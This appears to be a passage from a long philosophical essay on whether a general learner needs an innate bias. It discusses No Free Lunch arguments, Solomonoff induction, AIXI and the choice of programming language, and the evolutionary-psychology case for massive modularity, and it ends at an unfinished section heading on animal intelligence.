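Ebtekar and colleagues prove that learning a bias from experience itself requires a bias. Someone who has solved many problems in which simple rules worked might reasonably expect a simple rule to work in the next, but this expectation assumes that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones.

Suppose a learner faces a series of problems, each with its own function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. There are 19¹⁹ such functions, about two septillion. If each is given a number, the series itself can be treated as a single function from each problem's position to the number of its solution. The counting proof then applies to the series. However many problems the learner has seen, even with their complete solutions, the possible continuations of the series are divided equally among all two septillion functions for the next problem. If every problem so far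 had a straight-line solution, a learner with no preference among series would still consider a straight line no more likely than any other function for the next one.

The same proof bears on Yudkowsky's reply to the sceptic, which is that natural selection explains why brains have expectations that fit the world. Selection is also a kind of learning, and Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy population to find out what it needs. The population is infinite, and each creature is born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. There is one input each day, and a creature survives only if its function returns that same number. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

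All the survivors now get 4, 8 and 11 right. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, they are no better prepared for a new input on day four. One in 19, about 5 per cent, will survive it, just as on day one. Selection has removed the creatures that failed the old tests, but the survivors' answers to the new one are as evenly divided as the first generation's were.

The result changes if the starting population is slightly uneven. Suppose that one creature in a thousand is born with the plain function, which returns every number unchanged, and that the others are spread evenly over all the functions. Each day, 18 out of 19 of the others die and all the plain creatures survive. After three days the plain creatures make up about 87 per cent of the survivors, and about 88 per cent of the population survives day four. Even if only one creature in a million started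 with the plain function, plain creatures would make up about 98 per cent of the survivors after six different inputs.

But the unevenness has to be of the right sort. Suppose the favoured one in a thousand had the rival function with the three brackets. These creatures would pass the first three tests equally well and come to make up 87 per cent of the population. They would all die on day four, because their function returns the right number only at 4, 8 and 11. Fewer than one creature in a hundred would survive, which is much worse than chance.

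Carruthers's remark that nobody can learn how to learn from nothing is therefore true of species as well as individuals. But the starting point need not contain any knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in evolution the unevenness came from chemistry. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, perhaps even before life began, so functions that a simple circuit can compute turn up more often than others, and selection could build on that unevenness.

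The result for learning to learn is therefore less discouraging than it may sound. A learner can learn a great deal about future problems from past ones if it starts with even a slight bias towards series of problems that have something in common. But it cannot get that initial bias from past problems, or use them to prove that the bias was a good one.

### Real problems are not a uniform sample

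The standard objection to the averaging theorems is that nobody should expect every possible problem to be equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this assumption misguided and apparently absurd. They point out that every raven people have seen has been black, and that it is hard to believe the next is just as likely to be white, red, or half black and half white. They add that general intelligence would be a futile idea if the theorems described our situation, and that experience suggests otherwise.

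Goldblum and colleagues explain more exactly why a uniform draw is odd, measuring the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so hardly any long strings have a short program. Among strings of 0s and 1s of any given length, at most about two in a million have a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string. A problem drawn uniformly will almost certainly have no pattern for any learner to find. Real data are usually full of patterns and can be compressed a good deal, as the same researchers confirmed with neural networks. On this view, the theorem is true mainly because it averages over problems that no learner can solve.

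Turning this into a justification of induction is harder. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss Mitchell's assumption that a hypothesis that fits enough examples will also fit unseen ones. They acknowledge the criticism that people believe this only because it has worked so far, which is the circularity Hume identified. The assumption also cannot be true of every hypothesis, since two that fit the same examples may disagree about the next one, so it has to be limited to some favoured kind, such as simple hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar argument against Goldblum and colleagues. They argue that a string is simple only relative to some language for describing it, and that past success with one language cannot show that it will keep working.

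That is a fair reply if the aim is to answer Hume. But the blank-slate objection is about whether a mind of wide competence could exist at all. For that, it is enough that the world has patterns and that some learner is biased towards them. Nobody has to prove in advance that the patterns will last. The complaint about uniform draws does not apply to the absolute theorems, because they do not average over anything. But the textbook version guarantees only that each learner does badly on some task, and Belot's proof that failures far outnumber successes covers all possible sequences, not just the ones a learner is likely to meet.

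So the need for a bias survives the objection. But the theorems do not imply that every kind of problem needs its own specially made learner, although people sometimes conclude this. The toy population shows why. Suppose nine tenths of the creatures are spread evenly over all the functions, and the remaining tenth are divided equally among 100,000 favoured functions, so that each has one creature in a million. Now suppose the right function is one of the 100,000, no matter which. As long as no other favoured function gives the same answers on the first six inputs, about 98 per cent of the survivors after six days will have the right one. The same population, with no adjustment, can learn any of 100,000 different rules. Averaged over all two septillion functions, however, its successes would be too few to notice.

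## The weakest bias that could be enough

In the last example, a population could learn any of 100,000 rules because each rule had a small head start. This would also work with a much longer list of rules. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a learner that gives a head start to every pattern a computer can generate. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with no knowledge of any subject.

It predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every inductive problem can take this form. Asking about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven means asking how a record of observations will continue, and a computer can store any record as 0s and 1s. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) warns that joining separate records into one sequence may add information that none of them contained.

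The method has four steps:

1. Take every program that some fixed computer can run, and treat each one as a hypothesis about where the digits come from.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.
3. Remove every program whose output disagrees with the digits seen so far.
4. Average the predictions of the remaining programs according to their weights.

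The weights have a natural interpretation. If someone typed a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of typing a particular 10-bit program would be 1/1,024. The probability of seeing a sequence that begins with the digits x is then the chance that a program typed in this way would print x first:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers the programs whose output begins with x. It leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of a program already in the sum, since otherwise the total could exceed 1. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

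*Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, traces Solomonoff's method partly to two old pieces of advice. Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest one. Solomonoff's learner keeps them all but gives the simplest ones the most weight.

### Predicting what follows 010101

Suppose the digits so far are 010101. The full calculation involves infinitely many programs, but four programs in an invented language are enough to show how it works.

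| Program | Length | Weight | After 010101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | Fails at the second digit |
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | Fits, and predicts 0 |
| Print 01 twice, then 0 for ever | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | Fails at the sixth digit |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 for ever | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | Fits, and predicts 1 |

Two programs remain. The one that predicts 0 is five bits shorter than the other, so it has 32 times the weight, and the chance that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

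A learner that gave every sequence the same weight would still give even odds, like the reasoner who weighted all arrangements of black and white objects equally.

If the next digit is 0, that rules out the program that switches to 1s after three pairs. Other programs alternate for longer before they switch, but each has to specify when to switch, and a later switch usually takes more bits to specify. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about a run of 0s, where the probability that the next digit is a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer.

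### How much the learner can lose

Solomonoff's learner can start badly, but there is a limit to its total log loss. The log loss for each digit depends on the probability the learner gave to the digit that came up. It is 0 if the learner was certain of that digit, 1 if it gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4, and 1 more for each further halving.

Suppose that the digits really do alternate for ever, as the 10-bit program predicts. That program has a weight of 1/1,024 in the sum from the start, so the learner gives the first million digits, taken together, a probability of at least 1/1,024. Its penalties over those digits therefore add up to at most 10. The learner that gives even odds gets a penalty of 1 for every digit, or a million in total. If Solomonoff's learner always guesses the digit it gives the higher probability, each wrong guess comes with a penalty of at least 1, so it will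 make no more than ten wrong guesses, however long the sequence continues.

The same is true of any computable source, meaning any source of digits that a program can simulate. The learner's total penalty exceeds that of someone who knew the source from the beginning by at most the length of the source's program in bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves this in one line, using only the fact that the source's program has a fixed share of the average. The source may involve chance. Nobody can predict every toss of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but the learner will soon do almost as well as someone who knows that probability.

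This is consistent with the counting proof that learning needs a bias. Averaged over all possible sequences, Solomonoff's learner guesses no better than any other. It does well on the sequences that programs can produce, which are a tiny minority. Putnam's trick of running a learner and reversing its predictions doesn't give a computable sequence that defeats this learner, because no computer can run it. The reversed sequence still exists mathematically, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the learner would guess every digit of it wrongly, while one of two fixed rules, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time.

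### Adding actions and rewards

Solomonoff's learner only makes predictions. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it into AIXI, an agent that also acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how AIXI works. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs by length and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It then works out which way of acting would bring the most reward on average across all the programs, with later rewards counting for less, and takes the first action in that plan.

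In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg used the same ingredients to define intelligence, which they understood as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It is one of several rival definitions of general intelligence. Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν)

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
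- ν (nu) is an environment, and Σ means that the terms for all computable environments are added together.
- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν on a chosen computer, so 2^−K(ν) is the weight of that environment.
- V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs took 2, 3 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An agent that got a reward of 0.8 in the first and nothing in the others would score 0.2, and so would an agent that got 0.4 in all three. Succeeding in more environments raises the score, but success in simple environments counts for more. AIXI is defined to maximise this sum, so it gets the highest possible score. Even AIXI cannot score 1, because the real sum includes an environment that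 gives no reward whatever the agent does.

### What is still built in

A good deal remains built into these ideal agents:

- a programming language in which to write the hypotheses
- a preference for short programs
- a rule for updating the weights
- in AIXI's case, a reward signal and a procedure for pursuing it

Without the reward, AIXI would be like the satellite navigation unit with no destination.

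Some preference for short programs is hard to avoid. There are infinitely many programs, but their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a thousand of them can have a weight of a thousandth or more. Whatever weights someone chooses, all but a few of the long programs will have very small ones. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity itself contributes to the guarantee. The proof requires only that every program has a positive weight, and a program's weight determines how long the learner may take to adopt it.

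On one reading, the learner also assumes that the world is computable, which is hard to establish. Sterkenburg gives another reading that avoids this assumption, because the learner's total penalty stays within a fixed distance of any computable predictor's on every sequence.

Nothing on the list is about faces, language, food or any other subject. In terms of Marcus's equation, the agent has innate algorithms and an innate format for representing things, but hardly any innate knowledge. This is a serious problem for premise 1, that a general intelligence would have no preconceptions. The premise assumes that a mind which favours some patterns must be unfit for others. Solomonoff's learner favours some patterns but can learn any computable one, and it makes only a limited number of mistakes on those it disfavours.

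### The choice of language

The main objection to all this is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two Python programs. One prints 0 for ever and takes two lines. The other prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever, and takes six lines because it has to count. The difference in length seems to explain why we should expect a run of 0s to continue. But another language could have a single command for ten 0s followed by 1s, and a learner that used it would expect the switch. This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, and Neth calls such a language "gruesome".

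The same thing can happen with 010101. Suppose a perverse language has a 3-bit program that prints 01 three times and then 1 forever, while the program that prints 01 over and over still takes 10 bits. The first program has 128 times the weight of the second, so the learner gives odds of 128 to 1 that the next digit is 1.

Defenders reply that the mistake will not last. If the next digit is 0, the 3-bit program is ruled out and the learner recovers. More generally, any universal language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, switching languages adds at most 500 bits to any program and at most 500 to the learner's total penalty. Different languages also almost surely lead to the same predictions in the end.

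However, the interpreter can be any length. For any finite set of data and any prediction about what comes next, some language makes that prediction almost certain. Neth concludes that after a finite number of green emeralds, the theory still gives no reason to expect the next to be green rather than grue.

### When a bad language does lasting damage

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is much worse off, because a bad choice of language may make it follow an arbitrary policy. For any policy that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing, they construct a language that gives a great deal of weight to one environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect the world to behave. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the environment gives no reward from then on, a state they call hell.

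Suppose the language makes hell 100 times as likely as the ordinary possibilities. If AIXI departs from the policy, its expected reward is only 1/101, or just under 0.01, even if the ordinary world gave the maximum reward of 1 from then on. AIXI will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01. It also never learns that the threat is empty, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while it obeys.

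A predictor with a poorly chosen language sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent may see only the results of the actions it takes. In Leike and Hutter's example, a task gives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and a policy predicts one digit in three correctly. With the wrong language, AIXI would follow this policy and do worse than tossing a coin. They also prove that AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score if the measure uses a different language from the agent. If the measure uses yet another language, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

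Languages like this one are hard to exclude as too contrived. One proposal is to require a short interpreter in each direction between the chosen language and some ordinary one, but this may not exclude the perverse language above. It needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary language. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the ordinary computer and the policy, and "do nothing" is a short policy. Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary language. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice of language by looking at how easily different machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution.

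The result doesn't hold if AIXI expects almost no reward from the policy, because it then has little to lose by abandoning it. An agent that cares only about its next reward also predicts well, because later punishment doesn't matter to it. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. One such agent eventually approaches the best possible average reward in every computable environment, whatever the language, but only by trying things that it knows are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, since the best possible reward there may be close to zero.

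These findings support the blank-slate objection in one respect. An agent can be open to every computable hypothesis and still have starting weights that permanently keep it from testing the one that matters. But the findings do not support the view that an agent with fewer preconceptions would do better. A slight bias toward finding things out would help this agent.

### Simplicity relative to what a learner has

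Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, responded to the language problem in 2026 by giving up on an absolute standard of simplicity. They measure simplicity by the length of a program that can use all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can get it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. *Hamlet* is therefore simple for these people, but not for a computer with an empty memory.

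Their main theorem limits how much worse the revised learner can do than any rival predictor, on any sequence. Up to a constant, the learner's total penalty exceeds the rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks. A program with next year's football results written into it would easily predict them better, but nobody has the information to write it. A second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create much information of this kind, even using random numbers. Trying to design a better predictor from the same starting point will therefore gain very little.

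This gives them a reason to prefer the plain rule in the puzzle where 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. A short program can select "every number goes to itself" from the first observation alone. No method available to the learner could single out the rival with three brackets without all three observations, because describing that rule takes about as much information as the observations do.

The reply is a good answer to why a learner should not use some other method. It is less helpful on whether the method will work, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure it will predict accurately. They also concede that when the learner's information is finite, the revised method is just the original one with a different language. So the method still depends on language, although the language now comes from the learner's situation rather than a theorist's choice. The theorem also applies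 only to predictions scored by log loss, so it doesn't protect an agent like AIXI from a threat that the agent never tests.

Ebtekar and colleagues name four critics of the idea that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard" for learning: Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg. Neth argues that its defenders rely on two conflicting replies. They answer objections to the choice of language by saying that predictions made with different languages converge in the long run, and they answer the objection that the predictions are uncomputable by saying that people can approximate them. But computable approximations need not converge in the long run, and more evidence may even drive two of them towards complete disagreement. The 2026 version avoids part of this dilemma because it doesn't need predictions made with different languages to converge, but its predictions are still uncomputable.

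Sterkenburg, writing some months before that version appeared, thinks this is the deeper problem. A universal method of prediction ought to be computable and do as well as any computable method, but Putnam's argument shows that no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method, though some might say that Solomonoff's comes as close as possible.

### What the ideal leaves out

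The problem is the third step, removing the programs that fail. Suppose a program prints 010101 and then stops printing. It may print another digit later, or it may never do so. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, and this makes Solomonoff's sum impossible to compute. Waiting does not solve the problem, because even a simple machine can run for a very long time before it stops. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, among machines of a standard type with only five internal states, the longest-running one that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine takes so many steps to stop that the number of atoms in the universe is negligible by comparison.

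A computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but each estimate may be worse than the last, so there is no way to tell how close the current one is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the method has to stop at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

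A learner could also run all the programs at once and give the shorter ones more time. Under one such scheme, a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the computer's time, and a 40-bit program about a trillionth. This works for patterns that short, fast programs can produce. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes an efficient method of prediction, but the method depends on the unproven assumption that a computer can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a time limit.

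A program that forecasts the weather or recognises a face would take many thousands of bits, so a search that started with the shortest programs would never reach it in practice. Any real learner has to try some long programs before most of the shorter ones, and its designers or natural selection have to determine which ones it tries first.

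## Evolutionary psychology's case against an all-purpose mind

In humans, natural selection had to determine which programs the mind tries first. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think it did so in great detail. In their view, every normal person develops many specialised programs, each suited to a problem our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced for thousands of generations, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators.

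Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, attack what they call the Standard Social Science Model, the view that the mind starts with a few general-purpose learning devices and gets almost everything else from the surrounding culture. This view appeals to people for the same reason as premise 1 of the blank-slate objection (that a general intelligence would have no preconceptions). A mind with no built-in restrictions seems free to do whatever the situation requires.

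They reply that this confuses two kinds of flexibility. A lump of clay can take any shape, but nothing guides it towards a useful one. Most of the things an animal could do would kill it within hours, days or weeks, so an animal that varied its behaviour freely would soon die. To be usefully flexible, it needs a goal, such as finding food, and a way to work out which action will achieve that goal in the present circumstances, and removing built-in structure provides neither.

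Tooby and Cosmides accept premise 2, that a mind with no preconceptions could neither learn nor act, but they reject premise 1. They think humans are unusually flexible because humans have more instincts than other animals, an idea they take from the psychologist William James. In their view, natural selection produced a broad mind by bundling many narrow programs together. They name seventeen, including programs for friendship, tool use and grammar, and end the list with "and so on". Some supporters put the total in the hundreds or thousands.

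### No single measure of success

A learner must be able to tell success from failure, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that no single test does this for every task. Judging the distance to a branch correctly has nothing in common with choosing a nutritious food or avoiding an infection. Elsewhere they say that a woman who used her criteria for choosing food to choose a mate would end up with a very strange one.

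These successes all helped our ancestors leave descendants. But nobody can see how many descendants an action will eventually produce, so nobody can learn from that number. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a mind needs at least as many specialised adaptations as there are recurring tasks with different standards of success.

This is a good argument for many built-in standards, but a weaker one for many ways of thinking. A child might have separate innate signals for sweetness, pain, warmth and company, and use the same learning method to seek some and avoid others. AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent, would work the same way if its designer calculated the reward from a dozen sources.

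### What one life cannot reveal

People cannot learn some useful facts from their own experience. Children of close relatives are more likely to have inherited diseases, but one family has too few children to reveal the pattern. According to a theory named after Edvard Westermarck, people lose sexual interest in those they grew up with. This would stop most brothers and sisters from having children together, even if they know nothing about genetics. Tooby and Cosmides also cite Margie Profet's theory that pregnancy sickness protects the foetus from toxins in food. They write that natural selection could "observe" such relationships because different designs arose over thousands of generations and the ones with the best results survived.

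A lone learner has no good answer to this, but people can pool their observations, and a hospital's records may show what no parent could notice. Tooby and Cosmides anticipate part of this reply, calling it a shell game to say that useful knowledge comes from other people, since somebody had to acquire it first. Their objection is fair for the Stone Age, but they also claim that no general-purpose system could learn these relationships. That claim is too strong, since doctors and statisticians have found relationships of this kind with methods that work on any subject.

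### Too many things to do

Suppose a person can do any of 100 things each minute, such as raising an arm or tossing a book. Tooby and Cosmides use this figure and consider it a gross underestimate. The number of possible sequences grows a hundredfold every minute:

| Time | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 |
| 3 minutes | 1 million |
| 6 minutes | 1 trillion |
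| 1 hour | 10¹²⁰ |

Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion. A computer that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have finished all the 17-minute sequences by now, but fewer than half of the 18-minute ones. Any mind that acts must therefore rule out nearly all of its options without examining them.

The same difficulty affects learning. A child who hears "cup" while someone points at a cup could take the word to mean the handle, the porcelain, or a cup on a saucer. Children learn the intended meaning because they assume a new word refers to a whole object and to other objects of the same type.

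But a mind can drastically reduce its options without a separate program for each subject. Suppose hunger and habit leave only two serious options each minute. An hour then contains about 1.2 billion billion possible sequences, which the same computer could check in just over a second. Planning in larger steps also helps, since someone who divides the hour into six ten-minute tasks, with five options for each, has only 15,625 plans to compare. Hunger is an innate motive, but habit and planning in steps work for almost any activity. The calculation shows that a mind needs some way of narrowing its options, but that method could be quite general.

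### The frame problem

The frame problem is how to tell which facts and consequences are relevant without checking them all. Suppose a household robot learns that someone has moved the kitchen table. It should conclude that the bowl on the table has moved too, and that the way to the back door may now be clear. It has no reason to reconsider the price of milk or the date of the French Revolution. People ignore such facts without noticing. A robot that checked every stored fact for relevance would get slower as it learned more.

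Giving the robot rules about what tends to be relevant would only repeat the problem, as Wheeler and Atkinson explain in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, because the robot would then have to find the rules relevant to moving tables. They also report a puzzle from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system presumably has to retrieve an item before it can judge whether the item is relevant, but it needs to avoid retrieving everything.

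Tooby and Cosmides propose that a mind starts with "frames", built-in ways of dividing up a situation. In a spatial frame, people are solid objects that cannot pass through walls. In a coalition frame, which suits a football match or a war, the same people belong to two sides with conflicting goals. Each frame highlights certain facts and possible responses to them. The world does not determine which frame to apply, so a mind must have some frames before it can learn. Natural selection has to supply them in animals, as a programmer can in a machine.

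Evolutionary psychologists found support in the artificial intelligence of the time. Programmers had found that they had to build in a good deal of knowledge about blocks just to get a program to move a few of them around. This shows that such programs needed the knowledge, but it leaves open whether a better learner could have acquired most of it from experience, starting with a few broad frames such as objects and causes.

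### The Iron Law of Intelligence

Tooby and Cosmides also argue that a specialized mechanism is more efficient than a general one. Insects have many features in common that other objects lack, so a frog can catch them with a simple bug detector in its eye. A mechanism that had to deal with all objects would have fewer common features to rely on, and a perfectly general one could rely only on what is true in every conceivable universe.

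This is true of what a mechanism can assume at the start, but a general learner that meets enough insects can learn what they have in common and apply it to the next one. Its disadvantage is that learning takes time and involves mistakes, some of which may be fatal. Tooby and Cosmides add that a mind with both kinds of mechanism can do at least as well as a purely general one. This supports a mixture, but it leaves out the resources needed to build and run the extra programs.

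Some evolutionary psychologists thought general methods could not solve certain problems, and their main example was grammar. Four-year-olds master it, but in 1992 no known general-purpose mechanism could. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince had found that general neural networks failed even to learn the English past tense properly. That evidence is now much weaker, because neural networks with no built-in grammar have since learned to write fluent English, although from far more words than any child hears.

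In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) proposed that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He inferred that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence will not appear just because engineers add enough transistors. To build it, they would have to combine many "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one area and hopeless elsewhere, as evolution did. The area in which the collection is stupid would shrink but never disappear.

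Tooby did not think this made artificial intelligence hopeless. Evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and he expected engineers to build savants that notice relationships no human has noticed. The hard part would be getting them to work together. They store information in different formats, so it has to be translated between them, and something has to decide which savant to use. For example, when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his fear of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety.

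The essay gives no proof of the law. The nearest mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, is much weaker because the disadvantages it guarantees may all occur on problems that never come up. Installing a program that sorts names alphabetically does not make a computer worse at arithmetic. Since 2015, engineers have greatly widened the abilities of single neural networks by making them larger and training them on more data. This counts against Tooby's prediction about scale, although such a network might contain many specialised parts that formed during training.

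### From some built-in structure to hundreds of programs

Even if Tooby and Cosmides are right that a mind needs a lot of innate, specialised structure, it might not need hundreds of specialised programs, because the structure could consist of information. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, calls this alternative the Library Model. *The library of the mind*, a blog post about his paper, describes it as a mind with inborn items of knowledge in place of many inborn mechanisms. One general reasoning mechanism might use innate knowledge about food in one situation and about faces in another, just as a person can use the same ability to read a cookery book in the kitchen and a field guide in the woods.

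Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists largely or entirely of specialised mechanisms. Samuels argues that the two main arguments for this view give no reason to prefer it to the Library Model, and he calls evolutionary psychologists' endorsement of massive modularity "unwarranted and unmotivated". He seems right about the arguments above. Innate knowledge about snakes would help a general reasoner ignore irrelevant options, and natural selection could stock the library with facts that no individual could discover.

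Wheeler and Atkinson make the distinction more systematic. They define a domain as an adaptive problem, or a set of related ones, and separate the mechanisms that process information from the information itself. This gives four possible architectures:

| | General information | Information about particular domains |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose mechanisms** | Too little to guide action | The Library Model |
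| **Special-purpose mechanisms** | Too little to guide action | Tooby and Cosmides's usual view |

Evolutionary psychologists reject mental architectures that have only general information. For example, the fact that two objects cannot occupy the same space is true in every domain, but it doesn't help much with hunting or finding a mate.

They compare the remaining two using robots. Shakey, an early robot, operated in a few rooms with blocks and wedges. It used built-in knowledge of that small world and a general-purpose planner to move blocks from place to place. So a general mechanism with specialised knowledge can handle the frame problem, at least in a world simple enough for the designer to specify in advance what is relevant. But Shakey was very slow, and nothing in its rooms moved unless the robot moved it. Rodney Brooks's later robots had separate layers for jobs such as avoiding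 obstacles and exploring, each connecting the sensors fairly directly to the motors. These robots coped with busy, changing surroundings, and one collected drink cans around a laboratory at MIT.

Natural selection favours the best design available, so Wheeler and Atkinson take the robot comparison as some evidence for specialised mechanisms. They admit that the robots' tasks were simple. The comparison also involved particular machines, and the slowness of an early robot planner is weak evidence of how fast a general mechanism could be.

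Experiments on human reasoning also support this case. In the Wason selection task, subjects decide which cases to check to see whether anyone has broken an "if–then" rule. They usually do badly with letters and numbers, but Cosmides and others found that they do well when the rule is a social contract and breaking it means cheating. A switched version of the task tests whether they are using ordinary logic and find it easier to apply to a familiar situation. Suppose the rule is "if you put a coin in the jar, you take a biscuit". Someone breaks this rule by paying and getting no biscuit, so logically subjects should check those who paid and those who got no biscuit. Most subjects given a rule of this kind look for cheats instead, checking those who took a biscuit and those who did not pay.

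So the subjects were not simply applying textbook logic. The result suggests that they have special rules for detecting cheats, although Wheeler and Atkinson note that some unknown general rule might produce the same answers. Even if the special rules exist, this is evidence for one specialised mechanism and little evidence for the other several hundred.

### What counts as a module

It is also unclear whether such mechanisms are general-purpose or specialised. A crab's shell protects it from predators that cut and predators that crush. The shell is general-purpose if each kind of attack is a separate problem, but specialised if the problem is being eaten. Wheeler and Atkinson find no principled reason to prefer either description, and they think the same difficulty arises for many mental abilities. For example, a program for recognising objects is specialised compared with vision as a whole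 but general compared with a program for recognising faces.

The word "module" has the same problem. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine typical features of a module, including speed, automatic operation and access to only a limited body of information. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, complain that critics of massive modularity attack this version, when evolutionary psychologists mean only a mechanism with a specialised function. This broader definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but also less of a threat to general intelligence. Memory, for example, could be a module because its function is to store information, even if it stores information about everything.

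Fodor himself thought that only part of the mind was modular. Vision can work with limited information, but deciding what to believe may require evidence from anywhere. Tree rings, for example, preserve traces of ancient bursts of radiation, so wood can provide evidence about the sun. A mind whose programs could never combine their information would miss this connection. Fodor's objection shows that people can do something modules alone cannot, but it doesn't explain how they do it. He admitted that such unrestricted thinking faces the frame problem in full, and he thought cognitive science had made little progress in explaining this kind of thinking.

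The anthropologist Dan Sperber has defended massive modularity even for this kind of thinking, though his *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) calls the proposal an "extremist thesis". He suggested that people have a module for thinking about their own and other people's ideas, which can judge whether an inference is valid or which of two beliefs is more plausible. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, reply that a mechanism that can judge inferences on any subject is a general reasoning mechanism, whatever it is called. The same could be said of whatever decides which of Tooby's savants to use.

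### New problems and old motives

Chiappe and MacDonald look for a position between the blank slate and massive modularity. They agree that natural selection would not have produced a mind with only general mechanisms, and that specialised ones are best for problems that stay the same. But nobody can inherit a solution to a problem that has never come up, and people solve such problems all the time. They argue that general intelligence evolved to solve these new problems, partly because the climate changed quickly and unpredictably over the last two million years.

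Their answer to the frame problem is that people have innate motives. Hunger makes food relevant to a child and most other things irrelevant, and the child knows the problem is solved when the hunger stops. The goal is innate, but the child can use any method that works, such as crying, copying someone else, or inventing a plan involving a chair and a high shelf. This answers the argument that there is no general measure of success, since a mind can have several innate measures and one flexible way of meeting them. It answers the frame problem less completely, because hunger doesn't determine which facts about chairs matter.

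Their best human evidence concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. One study they cite found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning. In another, people with frontal lobe damage scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of unfamiliar problems than healthy people with similar acquired knowledge. Reading also fits their account. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a program for it, so children must combine language and vision in a new way, usually with a lot of effort.

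Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that natural selection cannot adapt a species to novelty, because selection needs conditions that recur over many generations and a new problem by definition has not occurred before. He suggests that new problems are new only in their details and involve relations that have always existed, such as similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some things to occur together. Selection could therefore build in knowledge of these relations, and general intelligence emerges from the specialised adaptations that embody this knowledge.

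The two positions are closer than Koenigshofer suggests. The immune system can deal with germs that no ancestor met, because infection recurs even though particular germs do not. In the same way, problems that habit won't solve can recur even if each one is new. His account adds a plausible idea of what assumptions might be built into the general mechanism. But an adaptation to cause and effect would be useful for almost everything, so "specialised" means little here. It sounds much more like the broad inductive bias that a general learner needs.

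### General intelligence in animals

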